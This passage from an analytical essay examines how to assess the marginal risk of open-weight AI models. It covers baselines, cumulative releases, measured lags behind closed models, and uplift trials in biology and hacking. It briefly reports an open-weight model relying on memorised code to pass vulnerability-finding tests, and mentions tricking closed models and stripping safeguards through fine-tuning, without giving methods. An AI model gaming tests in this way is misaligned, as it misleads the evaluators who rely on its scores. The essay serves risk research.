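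This judgement was based on the evidence available in 2024, so it is a mistake to cite it as a finding that open weights are safe. NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* suggests treating the abilities of leading closed models as an early warning, since open models are likely to match them within months or years. It also acknowledges that marginal risk would be extremely difficult to quantify even with perfect forecasts of those abilities.

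An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary process for examining AI models that includes "open-source scanning", according to Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models* (2026). A White House official did not rule out further action.

The push for restriction has come mainly from concern about China. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that parts of the administration had already tried to impose de facto bans on foreign open models, and that Kimi K3 revived the effort. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that in early August officials were still negotiating limits on Chinese models separately from their framework for cooperating with developers before release. The administration had considered letting US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security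 and accepted liability for breaches. That would address the risk to American customers but do little about a criminal who runs the same weights on a private server.

### How the baseline changes the verdict

Suppose testers remove a new open-weight model's safeguards, train it further and score it at 62 out of 100 on a phishing test. The assessor counts a gain of at least 10 points as significant. The scores in the table are invented.

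| Baseline | Baseline score | Gain from the new model | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 32 | +30 | Significant |
| Closed model with its safeguards on | 35 | +27 | Significant |
| Best existing open-weight model, safeguards removed | 59 | +3 | Minor |
| Open-weight model expected in four months | 66 | −4 | A lead over existing models that lasts four months |
| Closed model that a user has tricked | 70 | −8 | No gain |

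Company policies differ on what to compare a new model with. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) quotes Amazon's safety framework, which measures a model against existing tools "such as internet search", and Microsoft's, which also counts open-weight models that are already available. The same model can look like a small step under Microsoft's wording and a large one under a literal reading of Amazon's example.

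Web search is a reasonable baseline for people who have never used AI for the task, and for measuring the effect of AI as a whole. It is a less realistic stand-in for what people would do without the model being assessed, because most of them can now use another AI model.

**A closed model with its safeguards on** is the right comparison for someone who gives up after a refusal. Using this comparison for everyone assumes the safeguards work, and Kapoor and colleagues warn against taking that for granted.

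**A tricked closed model** is the right comparison for a more persistent user, but its score of 70 assumes the user isn't caught. Suppose a scam takes 20 requests and the developer has a 5% chance of noticing and banning the user at each one. The user then has only a 36% chance of finishing (0.95^20). The developer may also soon block the trick. An open-weight model that scores 62 every time, on a machine nobody else can see, may be more useful to a criminal than a closed one that sometimes scores 70.

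**The best existing open-weight model** is usually the best guide to what a new release adds, provided that testers have put equal effort into testing both models. OpenAI relied partly on this comparison when it released gpt-oss. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* calls OpenAI's approach a "moving target", tied to the company's internal frameworks and without external oversight. Within weeks of the gpt-oss release, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability without publishing comparable evaluations.

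**An expected model** mainly helps to estimate how long a gain will last. It is a poor excuse for releasing a model now, because the forecast may be wrong. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also warns that if each company counts its competitors' future models as part of the baseline, all of them may behave recklessly because they expect the others to. Their forecasts would then be partly self-fulfilling.

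Comparing two models separately can also miss what they can do together. Suppose a scam has two stages. The existing model succeeds at the first 90% of the time and at the second 20% of the time, and the new model's success rates are reversed. Either model alone completes the scam 18% of the time, but a scammer who uses the better model for each stage succeeds 81% of the time. Releasing the new model makes the scam more than four times as likely to work, even though the new model is no better overall than the old one. The baseline should therefore be everything people already have, and testers should measure what changes when they add the new model.

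A release can also affect the safeguards on closed models. Williams and colleagues found that, as of October 2025, at least 6 of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks referred to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's framework, for example, allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer released a dangerous model without comparable ones. To do so, OpenAI had to rigorously confirm the facts, announce the change, judge that overall risk would not meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than the other developer. Even so, an open-weight release could lead to weaker safeguards on a closed model with many more users. Williams and colleagues doubt that this would be harmless, since some criminals may not know about the open model or may find it harder to use.

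### Ten small steps

A series of gains as small as the 3-point one in the table may add up to a significant increase. Suppose that web search scored 32 before anyone released an open-weight model, and that ten releases followed, each scoring 3 points higher than the last. The first scores 35 and the tenth scores 62. Each developer compares its model with the one before, finds a gain well below the 10 points that the assessor would call significant in a single release, and publishes. Together the ten releases add 30 points, three times that threshold.

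Each of those ten assessments is correct. The tenth developer added only 3 points, and withholding that model would have left everyone else with one that scores 59. But it would be a mistake to conclude from them that the overall change is minor. Policy researchers often call this the "boiling frog" problem. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies the point to open weights, and calls comparing each release with the previous one "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy".

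Test noise makes the problem worse. A tester needs about 2,200 questions per model to detect a 3-point difference between two models that score around 50%, using the common rule that a gap should be at least twice its standard error. Many dangerous-capability tests have far fewer. A developer could therefore honestly report "no significant difference" at each of the ten steps, even though about 22 questions per model would be enough to detect the whole 30-point change.

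### Fixed baselines and absolute thresholds

One remedy is to compare every model with the same starting point, such as the technology available in 2023. The tenth model then scores +30, which shows the total increase even if each model added only a little. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers at least say which kind of baseline they use, and that they prepare to reduce the combined risk before it becomes unacceptable.

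A fixed baseline has drawbacks too. It attributes all 30 points to the tenth developer, although 27 were already in circulation. It could block the release of a useful model even if withholding that model would barely hinder criminals. It also gets harder to measure over time, because testers have to find people who can work as if it were still 2023.

The other remedy is an absolute threshold, which limits total risk regardless of what came before. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives examples from older industries. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

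Nobody can yet set a comparable limit for phishing with an AI model, because it would depend on how many criminals try, what else they use and how well defences work. AI companies mostly use capability thresholds, such as "no release above 60 on this test". Ziosi and colleagues object that these thresholds are proxies for risk and often leave out context, such as who the attackers are. The same score can correspond to very different amounts of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

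A threshold also treats models just above and just below it very differently. In the example, a limit of 60 would have allowed the release of the ninth model, at 59, but not the tenth, at 62. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that several US states' laws create such a "regulatory cliff". Open developers who cross it could face uncertain liability for what others do with their models, with no clear way to comply. A limit also binds only the developers who accept it, so one who doesn't can release a model at 70 and make the others' restraint look pointless.

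European transport regulators use a third rule, under which a new system must introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. The baseline still moves, but risk doesn't accumulate because no step may increase it. The AI version tends to fail because it allows a small increase each time, and the increases add up.

An assessor can report more than one number. For the invented model, it would be useful to report +3 over the best open-weight model, +30 over the fixed baseline, and an estimate of victims per year with its uncertainty. The developer needs the first figure to judge what withholding the model would achieve. Governments and companies that run email services need the others because they have to cope with the total effect.

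### What the two sides disagree about

On 24 July 2026, 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir, published an open letter on open weights, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in Fortune. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists them with the full text.

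The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them. They argue that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that closed models aren't inherently safe because they too can be breached or misused. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Other supporters of open weights say restrictions would not keep the models from criminals. A Semafor columnist thinks enforcing a ban would be futile and recommends preparing for powerful models that anyone can download.

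Dario Amodei replied for Anthropic three days after the letter. He wrote that open-weight models can carry more risk than closed ones, partly because developers can barely monitor their use and can't withdraw them. He opposed a ban on US businesses using Chinese open models, arguing that bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

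Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, while the letter's signatories include Nebius, which rents out chips, Featherless, which hosts open models, and Unsloth, which compresses them. That is a good reason to ask for measurements, but not to assume that either side is wrong.

Testers can determine whether a comparable model already exists by giving the model being assessed and an existing one the same malicious fine-tuning and the same tools. They can also measure how long it takes to get around a closed model's safeguards. Only the developer knows how often it catches people who do so, and it doesn't learn about the ones it misses. Anthropic has disclosed that it banned users whose work could support biological weapons, which shows that monitoring catches some misuse, but not what share.

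Measuring whether defenders gain more than attackers is harder, though trials could help. In a hacking trial, researchers could give one team of defenders an open-weight model and another team a closed model whose developer has approved that team for security work, then compare how quickly the teams find and fix flaws. Closed models blocked Hugging Face's investigators and open ones helped them, which is evidence that openness can matter to defenders. Part of the gain might disappear if developers of closed models approved defenders more quickly.

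Supporters of a release also need to use the same baseline for benefits as for risks. If the release adds no danger because a comparable model is already available, defenders can already use that model too. The release may still offer a lower price or a more convenient size, but attackers benefit from those as well.

The answer may also differ by subject. Amodei worries that capable models could quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. Software flaws can often be fixed much faster, so we could infer little about biology from a test that found defenders ahead in hacking.

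No test can settle how much risk people should accept for the sake of cheaper models, privacy and independence from a few large companies, or how long to wait for proof of harm. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander argues for waiting, at least for criminal misuse. He expects a small AI-assisted disaster to come before a large one and push governments to act, but he acknowledges that attempts at bioterrorism may be too rare to provide that warning. If serious attempts occurred at random, on average once every two years, and AI went from slightly useful to extremely dangerous within one year, there would be a 61% chance of no attempt during that year. By then, people would already have downloaded the open-weight models.

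## How many months open-weight models trail closed ones

Whether an equally capable model would soon have come out anyway depends on how quickly open-weight models catch up with closed ones. The *lag* is the time between when an ability first appears in a closed model and when it first appears in an open-weight one. Estimates published in 2026 range from about two to eight months, sometimes for the same model, mostly because analysts measure different things.

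### Matching by release date

Most analysts take an open-weight model's score on a test, find the earliest closed model that scored at least as high, and count the time between the two releases:

lag = release date of the open-weight model − release date of the earliest closed model with an equal or higher score

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag with a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published the weights on 4 November 2026. Among earlier open-weight models, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind.

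By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag had grown from 64 days to 93 because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight release. If a new open-weight leader appears every three months and is three months behind when released, the lag climbs from three months to six before each new release and averages four and a half. "Three months" and "four and a half months" would both be correct, so an assessor needs to know whether a figure describes the lag at release or the average over time.

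Matching also ignores how far ahead the best closed model is. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another Artificial Analysis index when it was released in June 2026, level with a closed model 3.4 months older. Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60, and no open-weight model had reached that score, so nobody could calculate a lag for it.

*How far behind are open models?* uses a variant that shows these unmatched scores. It sets thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and counts the months between the first closed model and the first open one to cross each. It marks thresholds that only closed models have crossed as pending. Leaving pending thresholds out of an average probably makes the lag look too short, because they tend to be the hardest.

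Small errors in a score can change the lag by months. In Epoch AI's data, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, between GPT-5 (150.0, released in August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, released that November). Matching Kimi K2.6 to Gemini 3 Pro gives a lag of five months. If it had scored 1.6 points lower, it would have matched GPT-5 and the lag would have been more than eight months. An error of that size is quite possible, since Epoch AI's uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3.

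### The British hacking tests

AISI published its estimate for hacking in July 2026. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI rates 18 of the tasks as suitable for people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and 8 for experts with at least ten years' experience.

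At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 succeeded about as often as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. The evidence at the top level is thin because it has only eight tasks, so one task can move the score by 12.5 points. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also ran the models on simulated company networks. The main one requires a chain of 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. It kept pace with the newer Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether it lacked a hacking skill needed at that point or couldn't sustain a long plan. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models at hacking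 even when new. V4-Pro therefore lagged by at least seven months on this test.

AISI's overall figure of four to seven months combines GLM-5.2's results on the narrow tasks and the networks. AISI had earlier measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Those earlier tests were internal, so outsiders cannot check how comparable the two sets of results are.

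### CAISI's common scale

The American institute CAISI wants a single measure of ability from many benchmarks, even when some models have not taken all of them. It borrows *item response theory*, a method that exam designers use to estimate students' ability and questions' difficulty at the same time. In CAISI's version, each model i has an ability θᵢ, each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

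pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI collects the results of about 35 models on about 15 benchmarks and finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit those results. It then converts ability to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by ten.

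A gap of 200 points therefore changes the odds by a factor of the square root of ten, or about 3.16. If the stronger model has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task, its odds are 1. The weaker model's odds are 1 ÷ 3.16 = 0.316, and its chance is 0.316 ÷ 1.316, or about 24%. The same gap turns a 90% chance into 74% and a 10% chance into about 3%.

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro found a real gap of almost exactly this size, with DeepSeek's model scoring 800 and Opus 4.6 scoring 999. GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, scored 1,260, so on a task where GPT-5.5 has an even chance of success, DeepSeek V4 Pro would have about a 7% chance. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro similar overall to GPT-5, which was released about eight months earlier. This estimate of the lag still compares release dates, but it matches models by fitted ability instead of raw scores.

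The method assumes that a model with higher ability is better at every task, which doesn't fit DeepSeek V4 Pro well. It beat Opus 4.6 on all three of CAISI's mathematics tests, scoring 97% to 92% on one of them, but scored 14 to 17 percentage points lower on a hacking test, a private programming test and a test of abstract reasoning. CAISI weights five subjects equally, and using only the mathematics results would have given a much shorter lag.

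### Why estimates for the same model differ

DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about two months behind closed models, CAISI's overall measure gave eight months, and AISI's narrow hacking tasks gave five. DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report, while CAISI fixed its list before seeing the results and included two tests with private questions. Developers can tune models to public benchmarks, so I trust the private tests more. The difference between five and eight months is less troubling, because AISI tested only hacking and warns against applying its result to other abilities.

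GLM-5.2 has an even wider set of estimates. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers its general and hacking abilities and quotes Z.ai's own claim about coding.

| Measurement of GLM-5.2 | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own coding results | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | Two months at most |
| General index, as matched by yaroslavvb | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI, narrow hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
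| CAISI, hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, overall ability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

The four-month lag on hacking tasks is the best-supported entry because two government institutes found it using different tests. The longer lag on the networks may reflect a general weakness at long tasks. This lag matters more to an assessor worried about autonomous attacks than to one worried about models advising human hackers.

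A single lag in months would also have described an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, poorly. CAISI tested it in November 2025 and published its scores without estimating a lag in months. On one mathematics test, the model scored 93%, against 92% for GPT-5, which was then three months old. On the hacking test Cybench, it solved 40%, against 74% for GPT-5 and 47% for Claude Opus 4, which was more than five months old.

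The amount of computing that testers allow also changes the result. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by the firm Lyptus Research, which measured how long a hacking task, in hours of expert work, a model can complete with a 50% success rate. GPT-5.3-Codex managed tasks of 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens and 10.5 hours with 10 million. Lyptus put open models 5.7 months behind closed ones. It also found that the best models' task length had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, so an open model could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed model of the same date.

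Release dates also add some uncertainty. Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights two weeks after announcing the model, so counting from the announcement shortens its lag by half a month. For closed models, Raschka counts only those that are publicly available and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. This rule would exclude Claude Mythos Preview, which was never public.

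Newer models also have an advantage on older tests. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes tests in which the security firm Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Memorised code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Closed models also use memorised code, but matching compares a recent open-weight model with an older closed one, and the recent model was trained when more code and answers were public. The measured lag may therefore be shorter than the real one.

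### GLM-5.2's two scores on ExploitBench

ExploitBench tests how powerful an attack a model can build from each of 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The score is the share of up to 16 milestones that the model reaches, from triggering a crash to taking full control. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, with a standard error of 0.9 points, in CAISI's report of 8 July 2026, and 24% in the joint report by UK AISI and CAISI, published on 23 July and updated in August.

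Neither report explains the change. For the July report, CAISI used its own version of the test, with a feature called AutoNudge switched on and a limit of 300 messages per task. The joint report doesn't list these settings, so a different configuration or new runs could be responsible. The change could also be due to chance. If both scores have the same standard error, the difference between them has a standard error of about 1.3 points, and chance alone would produce a gap of at least 2.6 points roughly one time in 20.

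The discrepancy is small compared with the differences that matter. If all the milestones were equally hard, it would equal about 26 points on CAISI's scale, compared with a gap of about 276 points between GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview, which scored 57.2% in the July report. Still, assessors should compare scores only within one report. Comparing GLM-5.2's older score of 21.4% with a later model's score from the joint report would overstate the later model's improvement.

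### Measurements from late 2026

Epoch AI's latest general estimate, from May 2026, is that open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its index. Its October 2025 estimate was three months and 7 points. Epoch AI compares the 8 points to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Converting points into months from that pair alone would give about twice the estimated lag, so a gap in scores is a poor substitute for a lag measured in months.

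Epoch AI finds longer lags for particular abilities. Its *Open-weight models* lists a September 2026 test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture, on which open-weight models were about seven months behind. In October, Barry put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's index of hacking tests. NIST, which includes CAISI, had estimated a lag of about four months for the same model's hacking, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The two organisations combine different benchmarks, and a reasonable assessor would use the whole range of four to seven months.

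Raschka's December figures, the most recent, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind closed models and Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, 177 days behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro's short general lag is weak evidence of its hacking ability, because Moonshot removed security material from its training.

A matched score also doesn't guarantee equal usefulness. DeepSeek-R1 was only 130 days behind on Raschka's measure, but Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used it for economically valuable work. They say GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming jobs that customers pay to have closed models do. The claim about R1 is sweeping, but if it is even roughly right, the practical lag shrank more in 2026 than the index suggests.

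### How an assessor can use the lag

AISI describes the lag as *preparation time*. Defenders with access to the best closed models can use that time to find and fix the flaws that such models can exploit, before an equally capable open-weight model appears.

The lag is the most time defenders can expect to have to prepare, and many will get less. Suppose an open-weight model matches a closed one 120 days after the closed one's release. A software supplier waits 30 days for access to the closed model and spends 60 days finding and fixing flaws, and its slowest customers take another 45 days to install the update. Those customers are still exposed 15 days after the open-weight release. A defender who never gets access to the closed model has no head start.

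Publishing a fix can help attackers before users install it. Epoch AI's list includes an October 2026 report in which GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks for six releases, before the updates had reached users. Defenders therefore need to count the days until their users are protected, rather than until they have written the fix.

The lag also helps estimate how long a release adds something new. If open-weight models usually match a closed ability after six months, and a particular release does so after four, the release has brought the ability forward by about two months. The usual lag needs to exclude models from the developer under assessment. Z.ai made both GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, for example, so a lag that relies on its models would be a misleading estimate of what would have happened without them.

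The next release sometimes shows how long an open-weight model's lead lasted. Kimi K3, which beat GLM-5.2 on the joint British and American hacking tests, became available to download 41 days after GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 therefore led open-weight models in hacking for about six weeks, though people who could run it but not the much larger Kimi K3 benefited from it for longer.

### Why sudden jumps break the estimate

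In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months by comparing GLM-5.2 with closed models from before those jumps. It says the result does not predict whether open-weight models will make similar jumps.

In a simplified example, closed models score 20 on a hacking test in February and 57 in April, and an open-weight model scores 20 in June. The measured lag is four months, which suggests that an open-weight model will reach 57 in August. But if open-weight models gain only 3 points a month, they will reach 57 in June of the following year, 14 months after the closed models did. The June measurement is consistent with both outcomes because it covers only the level that open-weight models had already reached.

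The fast forecast was about right on one measure. GLM-5.3, released in August, built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, against 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). A difference of six could easily be chance, so the two models, released four to five months apart, were about level. A strict matching rule, which requires the open model to score at least as high as the closed one, would instead pair GLM-5.3 with an older, weaker closed model.

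The gap looked wider on longer tasks. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once in Irregular's simulated attacks, while The Straits Times reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a separate assessment, though the tests were not identical. Astra may represent another jump in ability, so the time open-weight models took to reach GLM-5.3's level is weak evidence about when a model as capable as Astra will be available to download. Adding four to seven months gives a forecast of the first half of 2027, which should be treated as one plausible date among several. A defender preparing for the worst should plan for the early end of the range, and a developer who wants to argue that its release adds little should have to show that the early end is likely.

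### Why the past lag may not continue

Several things could lengthen the lag. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in November 2026 that the US had tightened its rules on renting advanced chips in Asian data centres to Chinese companies, and that Z.ai had allegedly postponed releases as a result. American companies have also made it harder to train on their models' answers. Tom's Hardware projects that the gap could be nine months, up from Mozilla's September estimate of three to six, but Raschka's measurement a few days later showed no such gap for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Chip restrictions would probably affect models still in training well before they affected those already available to download.

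DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's chips, which could soften the effect of the rules. The measured lag could also shorten if closed developers kept their strongest models for internal use, because the best public closed models would then improve more slowly. Open-weight models would be no closer to the best models overall, and outside defenders would lose the early access that makes the lag useful to them.

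The lag also depends on the choices of a few companies. If Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, the next open-weight leader might come from a developer in Amazon's position, about three months further behind.

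## Measuring how much the model helps people

Two models can have the same test scores and still differ in how much they help the people who use them. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, let people with little biology training consult several leading models while they answered hard questions. On a molecular biology test, a model working alone scored 49%, but novices who could ask the models anything scored 25%. Many tried to check the answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when they compared one model's answer with another's. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard short questions, novices with models scored 28%, while the best model alone scored 21%.

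A score also leaves out what the same people could have done without the model. To measure uplift, researchers have to compare how people do on a task with and without the model.

### A trial from recruitment to result

The usual method is a *randomised controlled trial*, like those used to test drugs. Researchers recruit people of a stated skill level and randomly choose who gets the model and who gets only the baseline, such as web search. Everyone attempts the same task, and judges score the results without knowing who had the model.

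Researchers need to assign participants at random, because more able people might otherwise choose to use the model, and their success would be wrongly credited to it. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a contest in which 120 teams using AI agents completed hacking challenges at a significantly higher rate than 958 teams without them. But the teams were not randomly assigned, so the difference could come from the AI or from better teams choosing to use it.

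*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a real laboratory, run by the non-profit Active Site. The trial recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant lab experience. An independent statistician assigned 77 of them to use the web plus closed models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off. The other 76 had the web with AI tools blocked. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. They had goals but no protocols or teachers. Couriers collected the samples under code names and shuffled the two groups' samples together before anyone scored them.

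Four of the 77 people with access to models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). This is a *null result*, meaning that chance could easily produce a difference this size. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values that fit the data) from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with any effect from cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to multiplying it by about 2.6.

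The other results suggested a modest benefit. In the model group, 69% succeeded in growing human cells, compared with 55% of the others, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The model group also succeeded about six days sooner and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models make success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

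### How many people a trial needs

Small trials often miss real effects. Suppose 5% of people succeed with the baseline and 10% with the model, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The number of people they need in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

where p₀ is the success rate with the baseline and p₁ the rate with the model. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With 5% and 10%, this gives 7.84 × 0.1375 ÷ 0.0025, or about 430 people per group.

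| Success with baseline | Success with model | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | About 2,300 |
| 5% | 10% | About 430 |
| 5% | 20% | About 70 |
| 40% | 60% | About 95 |

Active Site had about 76 people per group because it expected success rates of 19% and 40%. The tasks turned out to be much harder, and Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the observed success rates, their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The null result is therefore good evidence against a huge effect but only weak evidence against a moderate one.

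Smaller trials can prove even less. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the US with ten employees who had never done lab work. Half used OpenAI's o1, a closed model, as well as the web. The result was not statistically significant, and could hardly have been with five people per group. For successes that occur about 1% of the time, the paper suggests at least 100 people in the group with the model. With 100 people, there is still a 37% chance that none succeeds (0.99^100).

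Large trials are expensive. In reflections published by METR (2026), a co-author of the Active Site trial puts its cost at $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. At the same average, a trial with 860 people would cost nearly $11 million, though much of the cost would not grow with the number of participants. Researchers can learn more from a small trial by counting the steps each person completes as well as final successes, as Active Site did, but an assessor then has to judge how much partial progress matters.

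### A large ratio can go with a small difference

Researchers state uplift in two ways:

difference = p₁ − p₀

ratio = p₁ ÷ p₀

A model that raises the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.4% quadruples it, but the difference is only 0.3 percentage points, or three more successes per 1,000 attempts. A model that raises the chance from 40% to 60% multiplies it by only 1.5 but adds 200 successes per 1,000 attempts. To estimate harm, an assessor needs to multiply the difference by the number of attempts. Three extra successes may still be more alarming than 200 if each of the three could start an epidemic.

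Many studies also report an odds ratio. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that non-experts using leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The same odds ratio can correspond to very different changes in the success rate, depending on how often people succeed without the model.

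| Chance with baseline | Chance at 4.7 times the odds | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4 points | 4.7 |
| 5% | 20% | 15 points | 4.0 |
| 40% | 76% | 36 points | 1.9 |

Zhang and colleagues' headline figure, that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate, is also an odds ratio (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy rose 12 points, from about 5% to just over 17%, so novices with models were actually about 3.4 times as accurate.

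Their study had 57 participants. Ten people without a science background alternated between working with models and working with only the web, while 47 with programming experience mostly did one task under one condition. Some had up to 13 hours. The group with models did better on seven of the eight sets of tasks. On the eighth, everyone received the key scientific paper, and people without models scored 58%, while people with models scored 53%. That suggests the model adds little once people have the right document, though the researchers had accidentally left out part of the instructions for that task.

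A large uplift in the laboratory need not mean an equally large rise in harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters expected the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to be about twice as high if a repeat of the Active Site trial found a fivefold uplift.

### Trials run by developers

Developers mostly have people write plans, which is quicker and safer than laboratory work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty et al., 2026), from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, reports a study of 527 people with a little scientific training. Each planned a fictional chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, with a pre-release model or with only the web, and experts graded the plans blind. Some used the model from the start, and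 others used it the next day to improve a plan they had written without it.

The researchers called uplift "material" only if both uses of the model brought a statistically significant gain of at least a tenth of the scoring range. Only the radiological plans met that standard. Yet experts rated 19% to 69% of the model-assisted work, depending on the field, as receiving expert-level instruction, so good teaching did not guarantee better plans. A modest but real gain could also easily miss the standard, because each group had about 45 people and the researchers corrected for testing many measures at once.

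After this finding, the developer retrained the model and strengthened its content filter, and a repeat test found no material uplift. For an open-weight release, the first result would be safer to use, because assessors can't rely on either change once people have the weights.

Nearly all of these trials gave people closed models. The clearest exception is a trial in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), in which ten novices with the new model Beam and ten with the open-weight Kimi K3 planned on paper how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Using a model that people can already download as the baseline is a sensible way to measure marginal risk. But a trial with ten people per group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference in average scores only if the difference is at least about 1.3 standard deviations, which means the average person in one group would have to outscore roughly nine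 in ten people in the other.

### Trials in hacking

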